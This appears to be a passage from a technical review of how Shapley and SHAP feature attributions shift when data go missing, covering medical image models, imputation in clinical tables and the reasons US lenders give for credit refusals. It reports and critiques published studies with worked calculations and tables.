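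$$\mathcal L_{\text{ignores image}}-\mathcal L_{\text{reads image}}=I(A;V\mid Q),$$

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. Suppose the image always settles a yes-or-no question. If both answers are equally common, ignoring the image costs 0.69 units of loss. If the wording makes yes correct 90 per cent of the time, it costs only 0.33, so training has less reason to make the model look.

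Training data also rarely include a question whose image is missing or wrong. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model fills the gap by averaging its answers over the images that usually accompany such a question:

$$p(a\mid q,\text{no image})=\int p(a\mid q,v)\,\hat p(v\mid q)\,dv.$$

This is the conditional removal rule applied to the whole image. Such an average is correct by the standard that Covert, Kim and Lee set for a model after a removal, provided the model also reports correspondingly lower confidence. Vohra similarly notes that melanoma is more common among older white men, and sarcoidosis among Black Americans. The error is presenting a guess about a group as an observation of a particular patient.

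To correct this, Ahmed and colleagues trained models to answer a question only when given the right image. Each question appeared in training four times: with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. Across 10 models and 10 kinds of image, not all of them medical, the share of unsupported answers to blank or wrong images fell from 45–88 per cent to 3–18 per cent.

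The models no longer invented answers for blank images. Most of the remaining failures involved an image of the expected type that didn't match the question, such as another patient's radiograph. Hospitals most need the model's help with these mismatches, because ordinary software can check whether a request contains an image but not whether the image fits the question.

Images can also deteriorate gradually, which makes it harder to define when a model should decline to answer. In *Beyond the Evidence Boundary*, Hao and Floresca (2026) added noise or blur to medical images in steps until they were completely black, and tested MedGemma with and without the option to say it did not know. They started with cases that the model had answered correctly and confidently. When the share of correct, confident answers had fallen to the accuracy achievable by always giving the same answer, MedGemma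 still answered instead of declining in 16 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset and the kind of degradation. Some of those answers may have been justified, because a noisy image can still show a disease.

Training a model to decline also makes it refuse some valid images. Ahmed and colleagues trained the same model four times, and the share of valid images refused ranged from 3.5 to 25 per cent across the runs. A hospital would therefore have to measure false refusals on the copy it installs.

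## Clinical and genomic tables with missing values

Patient records usually have missing values before a tester removes any. A model trained on them can learn from which values are missing as well as from the values themselves. This affects the model's predictions when another value goes missing, and which features are identified as important in an explanation.

### How values go missing

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing values by what causes the gap. A value is missing completely at random if the gap has nothing to do with the patient, for example because a laboratory dropped the tube. It is missing at random if the gap depends only on information in the record, such as the patient's age. It is missing not at random if the gap depends on the missing value itself or on something that nobody recorded. For example, a doctor may skip a kidney test because the patient looks well,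 so the missing result would probably have been normal.

A whole column can also be blank because a hospital does not record the item. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this blockwise missingness in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*. That hospital's data contain no information about how the missing item relates to the others, so filling in the column requires estimating the relationship from another source.

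Sometimes a blank means that no value exists. In UK Biobank, the year of a diagnosis is blank for people who never had the disease, and a parent's age at death is usually blank because the parent is alive. Kavaklı and Tek (2026) dropped the diagnosis years from *ITU-DESC*, their model for predicting dementia from UK Biobank data, because imputation would have given dates to people who never had the disease. They kept the parents' ages at death and gave living parents a code below the range of real ages.

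### When a gap predicts the outcome

Doctors test sick patients more often than healthy ones. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied the records of 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care. Patients with life-threatening disease (class 4 on the anaesthetists' scale) had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as healthy patients (class 1). A tester who simulates missing values by deleting them from complete records therefore works mostly with sicker patients.

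The decision to order a test can itself be informative. Agniel, Kohane and Weber examined 272 common laboratory tests at two large Boston hospitals and found that the order for a test often predicted survival, whatever the result (*Biases in electronic health record data*, 2018).

A model that learns from which values are missing can become dangerous when a test becomes unavailable. Suppose a hospital measures lactate, which rises when the circulation fails, only in patients who look seriously ill. Of 100 patients with the test, 20 die, and of 900 without it, 9 die. A model can learn to predict a 1 per cent risk of death when the lactate value is blank. If the analyser then breaks down, the sickest patients have blanks too, and the model may give them a low risk. Testing the model on the hospital's old records would not reveal the problem, because the blanks there still belong to healthier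 patients.

In *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the testing pattern alone can predict. They trained a transformer on 39 routine blood tests from 3,905 patients with multiple myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict which of 162 complications would appear in a patient's record within two years. Its mean AUROC was 0.734. A simpler model that received only the number of measurements and the period they covered reached 0.649, which is 64 per cent of the full model's advantage over chance.

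The full model may not use this information much. When Lübberstedt and colleagues shuffled which blood test went into which input, the AUROC fell to 0.57, although the frequency of testing stayed the same. The model therefore seems to depend mainly on the test results. But the shuffled inputs are unlike anything in its training data, so the drop in AUROC may overstate that dependence.

Kavaklı and Tek tried to keep the testing pattern out of their model by using random hot-deck imputation, which replaces each missing value with a random draw from the observed values in its column. This amounts to a single draw under the marginal rule. Filling gaps with the column average does not hide them from a flexible model, because thousands of identical entries stand out among measured values. They selected features ten times with different random draws and kept the 38 of 7,977 candidates that were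 selected at least eight times. The AUROC was 0.853 on 50,041 people kept out of training.

Kavaklı and Tek acknowledge that letting the model handle missing values itself can raise its measured performance. They chose not to do this because patterns specific to one study may not hold in clinics that collect measurements differently.

In a linear model with one feature, replacing a share $m$ of the values with random draws multiplies the fitted weight by $1-m$ on average. A test that 40 per cent of people never had would therefore get only 60 per cent of its proper weight. When one of a person's values is missing, their risk estimate also depends partly on which value is drawn, unless the hospital averages the model's scores over many draws.

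### Imputation and Shapley values

Vo and colleagues tested how well different methods of handling missing values preserve Shapley values. They used four public datasets, covering California house prices, diabetes patients, glass fragments and handwritten digits. They deleted values from each dataset completely at random, at rates from 20 to 80 per cent, and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared the results with the Shapley values from a linear regression on the complete data.

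They compared XGBoost, trained directly on the incomplete data, with six imputation methods followed by linear regression. The six were mean imputation, MICE, DIMV, missForest, SOFT-IMPUTE and GAIN. DIMV estimates a missing value from the observed ones by assuming a joint normal distribution, and missForest predicts it with random forests. SOFT-IMPUTE fits a simple pattern to the whole table, and GAIN trains one neural network to fill gaps and another to detect the filled values. The table gives the mean squared errors for two of the settings.

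| Method | California, 20% missing: prediction error | Shapley error | Diabetes, 80% missing: prediction error | Shapley error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, no imputation | 0.223 | 0.354 | 0.549 | 0.224 |
| Mean | 0.254 | 0.175 | 0.535 | 0.049 |
| MICE | 0.239 | 0.077 | 0.563 | 0.051 |
| DIMV | 0.239 | 0.054 | 0.574 | 0.050 |
| missForest | 0.174 | 0.061 | 0.660 | 0.058 |
| SOFT-IMPUTE | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.555 | 0.048 |
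| GAIN | 0.317 | 0.217 | 0.603 | 0.055 |

On the California data, missForest predicted prices best, but DIMV preserved the Shapley values best. XGBoost had the second-lowest prediction error in both settings and by far the highest Shapley error. On the handwritten digits, by contrast, missForest was best both at recovering the missing pixels and at preserving the Shapley values.

Prediction errors in the California results were about the same with 80 per cent of the values missing as with 20 per cent, which is hard to believe if that much of the data was gone. The diabetes results look more plausible. In those, the choice of imputation method mattered much less than the amount of missing data. Across the six methods, Shapley errors rose from 0.016–0.021 at 20 per cent missing to 0.048–0.058 at 80 per cent.

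A small calculation shows how good predictions can go with changed attributions. Suppose the outcome is $x_1+x_2$, and both features have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8. Half of the $x_1$ values go missing completely at random, and the analyst fills them with the average. The best linear fit then changes from weights of 1 and 1 to

$$0.53\,x_1+1.59\,x_2.$$

The regression relies more on the complete column, $x_2$, because it partly substitutes for the column with missing values, $x_1$. The fit still explains 93 per cent of the variance in the outcome, but for a patient whose two values are both present and equal, $x_2$ receives three times as much attribution as $x_1$, when they should receive the same amount.

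Predicting the missing $x_1$ from $x_2$ keeps both weights at 1 and explains 95 per cent of the variance, so the two methods differ little in accuracy. But a patient who never had the test for $x_1$ can still receive an explanation that lists its result as a reason, although the value was predicted from $x_2$.

### XGBoost's built-in handling of gaps

XGBoost needs no imputation. Each of its trees splits cases on tests such as whether income exceeds a certain value, and during training it learns which branch to use when the value is missing. A missing value therefore affects the score much as a high or low value would. By contrast, Vo and colleagues prove that in a linear regression with one feature and mean imputation, an imputed value has a Shapley value of zero.

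In the California data with 40 per cent of values missing, XGBoost's Shapley values were as high as 1.6 for missing incomes and as low as −1.2 for missing coordinates. The reference values for the coordinates ranged only from about −0.75 to 0.75. In the diabetes data, the attributions of missing values shifted further in one direction as the missing rate rose.

Vo and colleagues conclude that using XGBoost directly on incomplete data can seriously affect explainability. But they compare a tree model with a linear reference, and the two would have different Shapley values even on complete data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of missing values. Training XGBoost on the complete data too would have shown how much of the difference comes from the model type. On the California data, XGBoost's Shapley error was about 0.35 at every missing rate, which could reflect a constant difference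 between the models. On the diabetes data, the error rose from 0.063 to 0.224, so missing values probably did contribute there.

The unusual attributions may also be faithful. If a tree model treats a blank income as a high one, an accurate explanation should credit the blank. The fault would then be in what the model learned, because the blanks here were created completely at random and contain no information about the outcome. In hospital records, where blanks often are informative, the same behaviour can improve predictions until testing habits change. Sridhar and colleagues found that it can also increase missingness bias when the training data have few gaps.

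### Imputation quality and misleading importance

Shadbahr, Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of imputation quality on machine learning classifiers*, ran a larger comparison with clinical data. They predicted survival in datasets of 7,214 intensive-care patients, 1,756 breast cancer patients and 851 patients admitted with COVID-19, and also used two simulated datasets. They combined five imputation methods with five classifiers. In the intensive-care and simulated data, which were complete, they deleted 25 or 50 per cent of the values at random, separately for training and testing.

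The share of values missing from the test data explained most of the variation in AUROC. Increasing it lowered performance much more than increasing the share missing from the training data. The imputation method made only a marginal difference on the clinical datasets. A hospital that installs a model therefore needs to know how many values are missing from its own records, since a good result on nearly complete data may not hold for them.

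Imputation mattered more for the explanations, but the evidence comes from simulated data. Shadbahr and colleagues generated 1,000 cases with 25 equally important features, each designed to have symmetrically distributed Shapley values. They then compared pairs of models that both classified well, one trained on well-imputed data and the other on poorly imputed data. A more lopsided distribution indicated a misleading explanation.

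| Classifier | Imputation methods compared | Features with less lopsided Shapley values under MICE |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | MICE and mean | 21 of 25 |
| NGBoost (boosted trees) | MICE and GAIN | 19 of 25 |
| XGBoost | MICE and GAIN | 15 of 25 |

If the imputation method made no difference, MICE should do better for about half of the features. The random forest result is far from that, but the XGBoost result is weak, since 25 coin tosses produce 15 or more heads about one time in five. Symmetry is also an indirect test, because an explanation could have symmetrical Shapley values for every feature and still rank the features wrongly. The warning that poor imputation compromises clinical explanations is plausible, but the experiment does not measure how often this happens with real patients.

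The study also helps explain why accurate imputation need not preserve attributions. On the intensive-care data, MICE had the largest errors on individual imputed values but best reproduced the overall distribution. In a column with a standard deviation of 1, for example, filling gaps with the mean gives a root-mean-square error of 1, while filling them with random draws from the column gives 1.41. But using the mean removes all variation from the filled entries, and a feature's Shapley values depend on how much it varies.

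A single imputation can also make an explanation look more certain than it is. In *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, Golchian and Wright (2025) tested confidence intervals for Shapley values and two other measures of how features affect predictions. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true value in 95 per cent of repeated experiments. Filling each gap only once underestimated the variance. In most cases, only multiple imputation, which fills the gaps several times and includes the differences between the results in the variance, produced intervals that contained the true value about as often as they should.

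In a removal test, the repeated runs before and after the removal should therefore include repeated imputations.

### Columns missing at a whole hospital

Li and colleagues study data in which some hospitals have every feature and the outcome, but others lack one or more entire blocks of columns. They estimate how much each feature contributes to a model's accuracy across a population, using Shapley values of the model's average loss rather than of one patient's score.

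Imputing the missing blocks biases the Shapley values by an amount that depends on which other features are present. Suppose a hospital never measures $x_3$, and an analyst predicts it from $x_1$. The imputed $x_3$ adds nothing new when $x_1$ is already known, but when $x_1$ is absent, it carries some of $x_1$'s information and gets credit that belongs to $x_1$. The Shapley value averages over both cases, but the errors need not cancel. In experiments by Li and colleagues, imputation gave a mean squared error up to 3.1 times that of methods that avoid it.

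FUSHAP starts with an estimate from the site that has complete data. It then uses the features and outcomes available at the other sites to correct for chance variation in the complete site's sample, without filling in the missing columns. On real air-quality and clinical data, this reduced the mean squared error by a factor of about three to seven compared with using the complete site alone. In the clinical data, standard imputation could give a larger error than ignoring the incomplete hospitals.

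FUSHAP assumes that, after accounting for a chosen set of observed features, the outcome and the remaining features have the same joint distribution at each hospital as in the target population. It uses a statistical test to exclude hospitals that do not fit this assumption. In simulations, the test detected moderate mismatches 82 per cent of the time and strong ones every time.

### From a stable attribution to a biological signal

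Researchers sometimes treat a stable attribution as evidence that it reflects biology. A pan-cancer study posted in August 2026 trained LightGBM, a boosted-tree method, on data from 1,100 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of tumour data. It then added random noise to the inputs, omitted features in a structured way, and compared the SHAP rankings. The Jaccard overlap was 0.778 and the Spearman correlation was 0.858. Two lists of eight genes that share seven would have the same Jaccard overlap (7/9).

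These figures are aggregated across noise levels, so they do not show how stable the attributions were when features were omitted. Omitting a measurement removes even the information that noise would preserve, so high stability under mild noise could hide a large change when a group of genes is missing.

The gene SPRR1B ranked highly throughout the simulations. Contrary to the study's conclusion, this does not confirm that the model had captured robust biological signals. Perturbing a model's inputs can show that it consistently relies on a gene, but it would rely just as consistently on a shortcut. For example, in a dataset that mixes several cancers, a gene may rank highly because it identifies the organ a tumour came from, even if it has no role in the outcome.

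Another model might also rely on a different gene, because many genes rise and fall together and a model can use any of them. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested this with simulated data containing two groups of five features, with a correlation of 0.9 within each group. Across 30 models trained on complete data, 12 of the 20 pairs of correlated features had an unstable order. After 10 per cent of the values were randomly deleted, all 20 did. In the least stable pair, the order reversed about half of the time.

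Rare outcomes have a similar effect. In a related simulation with a correlation of 0.8, 7 of the 20 pairs were unstable when both classes were equally common, and 19 were unstable when one class was three times as common as the other. Serious diseases are often much rarer than the smaller class in that simulation. In the dementia study, only 2.27 per cent of people developed the disease.

To support a biological claim, researchers would at least need to find the same gene, or the same group of correlated genes, after retraining and in patients from another source. They could also check the method on simulated outcomes that depend on known genes, as Chen, Janizek and colleagues did with leukaemia data. Even then, the result would only show that the gene predicts the outcome. To show that it affects the disease, researchers would need an experiment that changes the gene's activity.

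### Removing groups of clinical features

Few studies remove whole groups of clinical features and measure how both AUROC and attributions change. Studies usually measure accuracy after each removal but compute attributions only for the complete model.

Linga, Ibrahim and Al-Dewik (2026), in *Machine Learning Triage of LDLR Variants of Uncertain Significance*, trained XGBoost to separate harmful variants of the LDLR gene, which cause inherited high cholesterol, from harmless ones. They removed one of seven groups of features at a time and retrained the model. For missense variants, which change one amino acid in a protein, removing the scores produced by existing prediction programs lowered the AUROC from 0.959 to 0.805. Removing any other group changed it by no more than 0.005.

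Losing those scores is a realistic risk. Two of the main programs, REVEL and AlphaMissense, each covered 87 per cent of the missense variants in the training data. Of the 1,092 variants of uncertain significance that the model was meant to classify, only 566 had both scores, so at most 73 per cent of the 776 missense variants in that set had both. The AUROC of 0.805 is for a retrained model, and the installed one, which fills gaps with the median, might do worse.

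Linga and colleagues computed SHAP values for a random forest trained on the same features, because their software could not compute them for the XGBoost model. They warn that the rankings are only approximate for XGBoost. They did not compute SHAP values for a model trained without the prediction scores, so the study cannot show which features' attributions increased when the scores were removed.

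Adding groups of features one after another gives similar information. In *Stage-specific machine learning prediction of cumulative live birth*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) predicted the success of fertility treatment in 1,234 cycles among women with few remaining eggs. The AUROC was 0.759 with five features known before treatment, 0.755 with the addition of two hormone measurements taken after ovarian stimulation, and 0.793 when embryo quality was also added. In the last model, the woman's age received 32.8 per cent of the total SHAP importance and embryo quality 29.7 per cent. SHAP values for the earlier models would have shown which features' shares fell when embryo quality was added.

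Liu and colleagues also compared five ways of handling missing data and defined robustness in advance as a difference in AUROC of less than 0.01. This criterion covers only predictions, not feature attributions. In the calculation with two correlated features, mean imputation and imputation from the other feature were nearly equal in accuracy but gave very different weights.

*A feature-stable and explainable machine learning framework for trustworthy decision-making* (2026) measures changes in both feature importance and predictive performance. It averages the relative change in importance for the ten most important features as a clinical dataset goes from complete to 30 per cent missing. However, it removes a share of the values rather than a whole panel of tests, so other columns may still supply much of the lost information.

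Lübberstedt and colleagues came closer to testing group removal, because they removed some features both with and without retraining. Without retraining, they removed each blood test by setting its value and the marker for its presence to zero. Removing either of two estimates of kidney filtration lowered the AUROC for kidney disease by about 0.04, and removing both lowered it by 0.086. Some of this drop may be missingness bias, because they had imputed every blood test before training and the model had only seen markers showing that the values were present.

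The contrast between removing a feature from the fixed model and retraining without it was clearest for age. Removing age from the fixed model hurt predictions of cardiovascular disease and death more than removing any blood test did, but retraining without age changed the median AUROC by only 0.004. The filtration estimates are calculated from creatinine and age, so a retrained model can recover some of the information about age from them. In an outside group of patients whose records lacked both estimates, retraining without age lowered the AUROC by 0.024. Attribution may therefore have shifted substantially from age to kidney function even though the AUROC at the original hospital barely changed. Comparing SHAP values before and after retraining could detect such a shift.

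## Credit decisions and the reasons given for them

US law requires lenders to give reasons to applicants they refuse, so a change in feature attributions can change the reasons an applicant receives even if the decision stays the same.

### The duty to give reasons

Since amendments made in 1976, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required a US lender that refuses an application to tell the applicant the principal reasons or inform her of her right to ask for them. Lenders call this an adverse action notice. Regulation B sets out the details, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official commentary on it. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024), many lenders choose the reasons by computing attributions with SHAP or LIME and listing the highest-scoring features.

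Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons a lender gives must accurately describe factors it considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal one. The lender does not have to give a set number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. It also does not have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. According to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

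These duties still apply in late 2026, although other rules have changed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* reports that the CFPB withdrew its guidance on notices and complex algorithms in 2025, including *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). In April 2026, the bureau removed the effects test, which concerns policies that unintentionally harm a protected group, but kept the notice requirements. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, describes an October 29 lawsuit over the removal or narrowing of three protections in Regulation B. Starting on January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will also have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan, according to Crosman (2026) in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*.

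The CFPB explained in a since-withdrawn circular that the notices help prevent discrimination and let applicants improve their credit or correct mistakes. An unstable attribution can defeat these purposes even when the refusal is right. In the German credit example from Hwang and colleagues, two runs of SHAP on the same refusal had no top-three features in common. If the lender had recorded the applicant's savings wrongly, only a letter based on the second run would have given her a reason to check that record.

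### The comparison group

The reasons a lender gives for a refusal depend on whom it compares the applicant with. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for lenders that use scores. A lender can identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who barely passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. It may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

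Comparing an applicant with all applicants can rank the reasons for a decision differently from comparing her with people who just passed. Suppose she gets 20 points for payment history and 30 for how much of her credit she uses. If all applicants average 50 and 55 points on these factors, her shortfalls are 30 and 25, so payment history ranks first. If people who just passed average 35 and 50, her shortfalls are 15 and 20, so credit use ranks first.

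In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) measured the effect of the comparison group on an XGBoost model. They simulated credit files with six blocks of features: revolving credit (such as cards), late payments, file age, recent credit applications, instalment loans and public records. The model refused the riskiest 20 per cent of applicants. In each of five simulations, they compared 400 refused applicants with people whose estimated risk was at most 0.3 log-odds below the cutoff.

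For each applicant, the researchers chose one group of 50 of these people at random and another of the 50 most similar to the applicant. Similarity meant how often the model's trees sorted a person into the same final branches as the applicant. Switching from the random group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32 per cent of applicants, although the model and the decisions stayed the same. Keeping the random group but training the model with a different software library changed the leading reason for only 3 to 6 per cent.

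One applicant has an account at least 90 days overdue and uses 53 per cent of a credit limit of about $31,000. The calculation starts from the record of each person in the comparison group and replaces its blocks, one at a time, with the applicant's. The table shows each block's attribution, which is its average effect over all orders of replacement and all people in the group.

| Block | Random group | Similar group |
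|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.87 | 0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | 1.14 |
| Age of file | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications | −0.18 | 0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The total is about the same in both columns. It means that the applicant's estimated odds of default are almost six times those of the people who passed. The random group also uses 53 per cent of its credit on average, so revolving credit explains almost none of the gap and late payments rank first. Everyone in the similar group has also paid late, but they use only 27 per cent of their credit on average, so revolving credit ranks first. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this applicant because the change was unusually large.

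When the applicant is compared with the random group, the age of his file is the second reason, even though his oldest account is more than 24 years old. The researchers designed the simulation so that a young file lowers the risk of people who use much of their credit. A letter that listed "age of file" without explaining its effect would probably make this applicant think his credit history was too short.

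Choosing a comparison group means choosing a removal rule. If $R$ is the group of 50, the score when only the blocks in $S$ come from the applicant is

$$f(x_S)=\frac{1}{50}\sum_{r\in R}f(x_S,r_{\bar S}),$$

which is the general removal formula with replacements drawn from $R$. A single reference person gives a fixed baseline, and a group of all applicants gives the marginal rule. The similar group is closer to the conditional rule, because the replacements depend on the applicant's own record. However, the conditional rule would ignore the applicant's values for the removed block, while the search for similar people uses them. For a linear model, changing the group changes only the average with which the attribution compares the applicant's value.

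Sudjianto and Burakov also studied real credit files from the FICO HELOC dataset of loans secured on people's homes. With a cutoff that approved half of the applicants, late payments were the leading reason for 39 per cent of refusals, revolving credit for 32 per cent and the age of the file for 20 per cent. They report these figures for only one kind of comparison group, so the study does not show how often using a different kind would change the leading reason in real files.

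A block of features can also be too broad to give as a reason in a letter. "Revolving credit" covers the limit, the balance and the share of the limit in use, and the block's attribution doesn't show which one to name. In the example, the applicant's limit is close to the average for similar applicants, but his balance is twice their average, so the letter should probably name the share in use.

### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

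*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* examines a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for these letters. The bank later filed a patent application for it. The procedure groups related features into factors that a letter can name. It then compares the applicant's score with that of an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the difference among the factors, and lists the factors with the largest shares.

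The paper argues that the law supports choosing a reference near the approval line. A letter must explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving her, and one of the commentary's two methods uses people who just passed. A reference near the line also shows her where she fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but the researchers' example uses a favourable profile set at the 75th percentile of each feature.

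This argument narrows the choice of comparison group but doesn't settle it, because both of Sudjianto and Burakov's groups were close to the approval line and still often led to different reasons. A lender therefore needs a further argument for whether to compare an applicant with all the people who just passed or only with those who most resemble her.

The law also leaves open how to treat factors that matter only in combination. In the paper's example, a short credit history and high credit use together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent applications add 2.5, regardless of the other factors.

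| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent applications | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |

A letter that gave two reasons would name late payments and recent applications. If the credit bureau had misreported the applicant's credit use, the letter would not prompt her to check that entry, even though correcting it would help her more than correcting either factor in the letter.

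Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem but could miss factors whose effects overlap. Suppose the model adds 4 to the score if either or both factors are bad. If an applicant has both, correcting only one would not change her score, so the ranking would give neither any weight, even though together they raised it. The paper concludes that a lender may use Shapley values but has to justify dividing a joint effect to decide which reasons to disclose. The commentary does not settle the question, because it requires lenders to name the principal reasons but not to state how much each contributed.

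Cheon and colleagues propose scoring each feature by its responsiveness, the share of possible changes to it that would lead to approval. In one of their examples, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor would gain approval with two loans or none, but not with one, so the number of loans has a responsiveness of 2/3. Adding a guarantor always leads to approval, so that feature scores 1. Age scores 0 because the applicant cannot change it.

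They also give an example from the Give Me Some Credit data, in which an XGBoost model refused an applicant. Changing any one of the four features that SHAP ranked highest, which included age and credit use, could not lead to approval, but changing either monthly income or the feature for multiple credit lines could. A lender could add this information to a letter, but it could not list only the responsive features, because the commentary forbids leaving out a principal reason and makes no exception for reasons the applicant cannot change.

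### Variation from retraining and sampling

The reasons can also change by chance when a lender retrains its model. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on data from 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, using the same settings but different random seeds. The models were almost equally accurate, with AUROCs between 0.774 and 0.781. Lin and Wang ranked the 79 features in each model by their total absolute SHAP values.

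| Feature | Rank in the 100 models |
|---|---|
| Credit limit | 1st in 96, 2nd in 4 |
| Two months late in September | 1st in 4, 2nd in 93, 3rd in 3 |
| September bill | 3rd in 56, 4th in 39, 5th in 5 |
| September payment | 3rd to 7th |
| August payment | 4th to 9th |
| Used revolving credit in August | 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st |
| Eight months late in April | 79th in all |

The rankings were therefore most stable at the top and bottom. The feature ranked last stayed there simply because only two of the 30,000 accounts were eight months late in April.

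To summarize the agreement, Lin and Wang used Kendall's $W$, which is 1 if all rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For $n$ features and $m$ models, with $R_i$ the sum of feature $i$'s ranks and $\bar R$ the average of these sums,

$$W=\frac{12\sum_i(R_i-\bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3-n)}.$$

The result was 0.9775, which corresponds to an average Spearman correlation of 0.977 between pairs of models. With 79 features, that correlation means a feature's rank typically differs by about five places (root-mean-square) between two models, which is a lot for a letter that lists four reasons. Ranks differed less near the top, but the rankings describe all accounts together, and one applicant's reasons may vary more. Lin and Wang advise lenders to examine a highly ranked feature more closely before citing it in a letter if its rank is unstable.

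Hwang and colleagues compared how much SHAP explanations changed after retraining the model and after drawing new background records. Retraining generally had the larger effect on German Credit, which has only 988 loans, while new background records had the larger effect on Give Me Some Credit, a much larger dataset. A plausible explanation is that models trained on a small dataset can differ more from one another. The software did not let the researchers fix all the randomness in how SHAP selects subsets of features, so some of the measured changes may come from that randomness.

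On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, one neural network's leading feature differed in 42.9 per cent of pairs of runs. A sampling method that chooses more representative records reduced this to 32.0 per cent. For several models trained on this dataset, explanations varied more when the prediction was confident, with a probability near 0 or 1, than when the probability was near 0.5.

Repeating the explanation for one applicant need not take long. Hwang and colleagues explained 9,000 cases in about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per case. A lender could run SHAP several times for each refusal and average the attributions. Grouping the features also reduces the computation. Sudjianto and Burakov used six blocks, which have only 64 subsets, so they could calculate the Shapley values exactly for each person in the comparison group.

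If two runs on the same model produce different reasons for a credit decision letter only because their background samples differ, the difference is estimation error, which more computation can reduce. If the reasons change after the model is retrained, both letters may be accurate, because each describes a different model. If the reasons change with the comparison group, both letters may accurately describe the same model, and more computation will not determine which one to send.

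Variation from retraining also limits what a removal test can show. In the Taiwanese data, the feature for revolving credit use in August moved at least 20 places in the ranking when only the seed changed, so a fall from 20th to 40th after a removal would be weak evidence that the removal had any effect.

### Losing part or all of a credit file

If a lender refuses an incomplete application that contains enough data for a decision, the commentary requires the usual specific reasons, and the lender may not give missing information as the reason. This could be a problem for lenders that use models such as XGBoost, which can learn to associate missing values with higher risk. Suppose an applicant leaves out how long she has worked in her job, and the blank raises her estimated risk enough for a refusal. A faithful attribution would show that the blank led to the refusal, but the lender could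 not give that reason in its letter. The lender would need to change how the model handles blanks or ask for the information before deciding.

The HELOC experiment leaves out people with no bureau data, because Sudjianto and Burakov dropped 557 of the 10,000 files for that reason. But their simulation shows how much the loss of one block would change a well-estimated risk. For block $j$, they define the conditional weight of evidence as

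$$W_j(x)=\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x)-\operatorname{logit}P(\text{default}\mid x_{-j}),$$

where $x_{-j}$ is the record without the block and the logit converts a probability to log-odds. The second probability is the average risk of people who match the applicant on everything else, so this is the conditional rule applied to a whole block. If the block raises a person's estimated risk from 10 to 20 per cent, its weight of evidence is 0.81.

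The first two columns of numbers give the difference in average evidence between people who default and people who do not. This measures how well each block separates the two groups, first by itself and then when the other blocks are known. The last column gives the share of people whose log-odds would change by more than 0.25 without the block, in a sample with extra refused applicants. A change of 0.25 moves a 10 per cent risk to about 8 or 12.5 per cent.

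| Block | Information alone | Information added to the others | Changed by more than 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1.51 | 0.80 | 76% |
| Revolving credit | 1.43 | 0.32 | 55% |
| Recent applications | 0.75 | 0.08 | 37% |
| Instalment loans | 0.68 | 0.01 | 1% |
| Public records | 0.12 | 0.05 | 5% |
| Age of file | 0.07 | 0.16 | 24% |

Data on instalment loans predict default fairly well by themselves, but a lender could remove them with almost no effect because the other blocks carry the same information. The age of the credit file is almost useless by itself but matters more in combination with other features, because its effect in this simulation depends on how much credit a person uses.

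These figures are for a lender that correctly estimates the risk without the block. An installed model that receives a missing-value code may behave differently. Lenders also usually see repayment only for people they accepted. Among applicants the current model refused, the evidence rose by an average of 0.54 for revolving credit and 0.74 for late payments when Sudjianto and Burakov calculated it from people whom an earlier policy would have accepted.

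The applicant from the earlier example shows how losing a block can affect both the decision and the letter. His estimated log-odds are about 1.5 to 1.8 above the cutoff. The weight of evidence is 1.05 for his revolving credit and 2.01 for his late payments. The lender would therefore probably still refuse him without the revolving credit data, but approve him without the late-payment data. This calculation is rough because the weights of evidence come from the true risks in the simulation, and the fitted model's typical error for refused applicants was 0.23 to 0.30.

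If the lender had compared the applicant with similar people, the original letter would have given revolving credit as the first reason. Without the revolving credit data, the new letter could not include that reason and would probably put late payments first. A stability measure that covers only the remaining blocks would show no change at the top, because late payments already ranked first among them. Using only those blocks is the right way to test the attribution method, but the applicant would still receive a different main reason for the same refusal. A lender should therefore also count how often the reasons in the letter change.

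If the whole file were lost, the simulated model would have no data, so the best it could do is give every applicant the average default risk of 8.7 per cent. They would all get the same decision, and if it was a refusal, the model would provide no individual reasons for the letters.

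## Observations at new hospitals and across patient groups

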